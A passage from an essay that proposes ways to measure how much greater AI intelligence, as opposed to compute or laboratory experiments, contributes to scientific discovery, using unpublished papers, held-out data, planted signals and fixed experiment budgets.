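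Another approach is to use unpublished discoveries. First Proof does this with problems that mathematicians have already solved in their own work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) did something similar in machine learning, giving agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a major conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

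Two cases are too few to show how well AI does research, but the method is promising because the authors know what a good answer looks like and the agents can't have read it. To compare intelligence with computing power, researchers would need to repeat the test on many papers and give several generations of models the same number of operations and the same experiments.

### Looking again at old data

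Researchers could give several reasoners, such as an older model, a newer one and a team of scientists, the same archive of old public data and the same number of operations. They would then check the findings against measurements that none of the reasoners had seen.

The check is essential because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 patterns and none of them is real. A standard statistical test with a 5% error rate will accept about 50. If the researchers held back half of the data and test those 50 on that half, only two or three will pass.

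Anthropic could run a version of this test with ART by giving earlier versions of Claude the same DNA databases, instructions and number of operations that the 950 agents had, and counting how often they find the repeats. If an old model finds them as often as the new one, the discovery needed computing power more than intelligence. The earlier models would have to be ones that Mestre's drafts could not have reached, which would also help to settle his complaint. Models trained after the announcement would be unsuitable because their training data could include descriptions of ART.

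If nobody finds anything new in an archive, there may be nothing left to find. Researchers can make sure there is something to find by hiding it there themselves. In 2010, to test their colleagues, a few members of LIGO, a project that looks for gravitational waves, secretly added a fake signal to the data, and their colleagues detected it.

The same method could measure how much room there is for greater intelligence to help. Researchers could hide signals of various strengths in random noise, and statisticians can calculate the faintest signal a perfect analyst could detect. If people can detect signals only down to ten times that limit, and a new model can detect them down to twice the limit, the model has got much more out of the same data. If people are already close to the limit, no superintelligence could do much better. This works only for signals that someone has thought of hiding,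 so it can't measure how well a reasoner notices something entirely unexpected.

### A fixed number of experiments

A laboratory could test how far thinking can replace experiments by giving every contestant the same problem, the same background papers and exactly 30 experiments. The problem might be to find the reaction conditions that produce the most of a drug. One contestant should choose experiments at random and another should use a standard statistical method, as baselines for the others.

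The laboratory could do this cheaply if it measured every combination of conditions beforehand and kept the results secret. Each "experiment" would then only require looking up a number. With 8 solvents, 10 temperatures, 10 catalysts and 10 reaction times, a robot could measure all 8,000 combinations. Every contestant would face the same reaction, and the laboratory could repeat the test whenever a new model came out.

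Existing studies of AI in laboratories usually lack such comparisons. DeBardeleben describes Google's Co-Scientist, a system whose agents debate and rank ideas in biomedicine. Researchers tested some of its proposals on real cells and molecules, but experts chose which ones to test, so the results depend on the experts' judgement as well as the system's. He also describes a study of how well AI can rank hypotheses. One method did better than asking a language model to judge, but it was still far from reliable. The hypotheses had also already been published, so a model might have had access to the results.

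A useful test would vary both the model and the number of experiments it can use. If a new model with 10 experiments does as well as an old one with 1,000, better thinking has replaced 99% of the laboratory work on that problem. If both need about 1,000, Kelly's objection to thinkism, that thinking can't replace experiments, holds for that problem.

The test would also need to vary the amount of thinking over a wide range. In the economists' formula with equal weights, ten times more thinking with the same experiments multiplies output by about 2.7 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.8, and by about 3.2 if it is 1. Chance could easily hide that difference. With a thousand times more thinking, the figures are about 8 and 32, which are much easier to tell apart. To measure the value of intelligence, the laboratory has to get the extra thinking from a better model given the same number of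 operations, because running the same model for longer would measure the value of compute.
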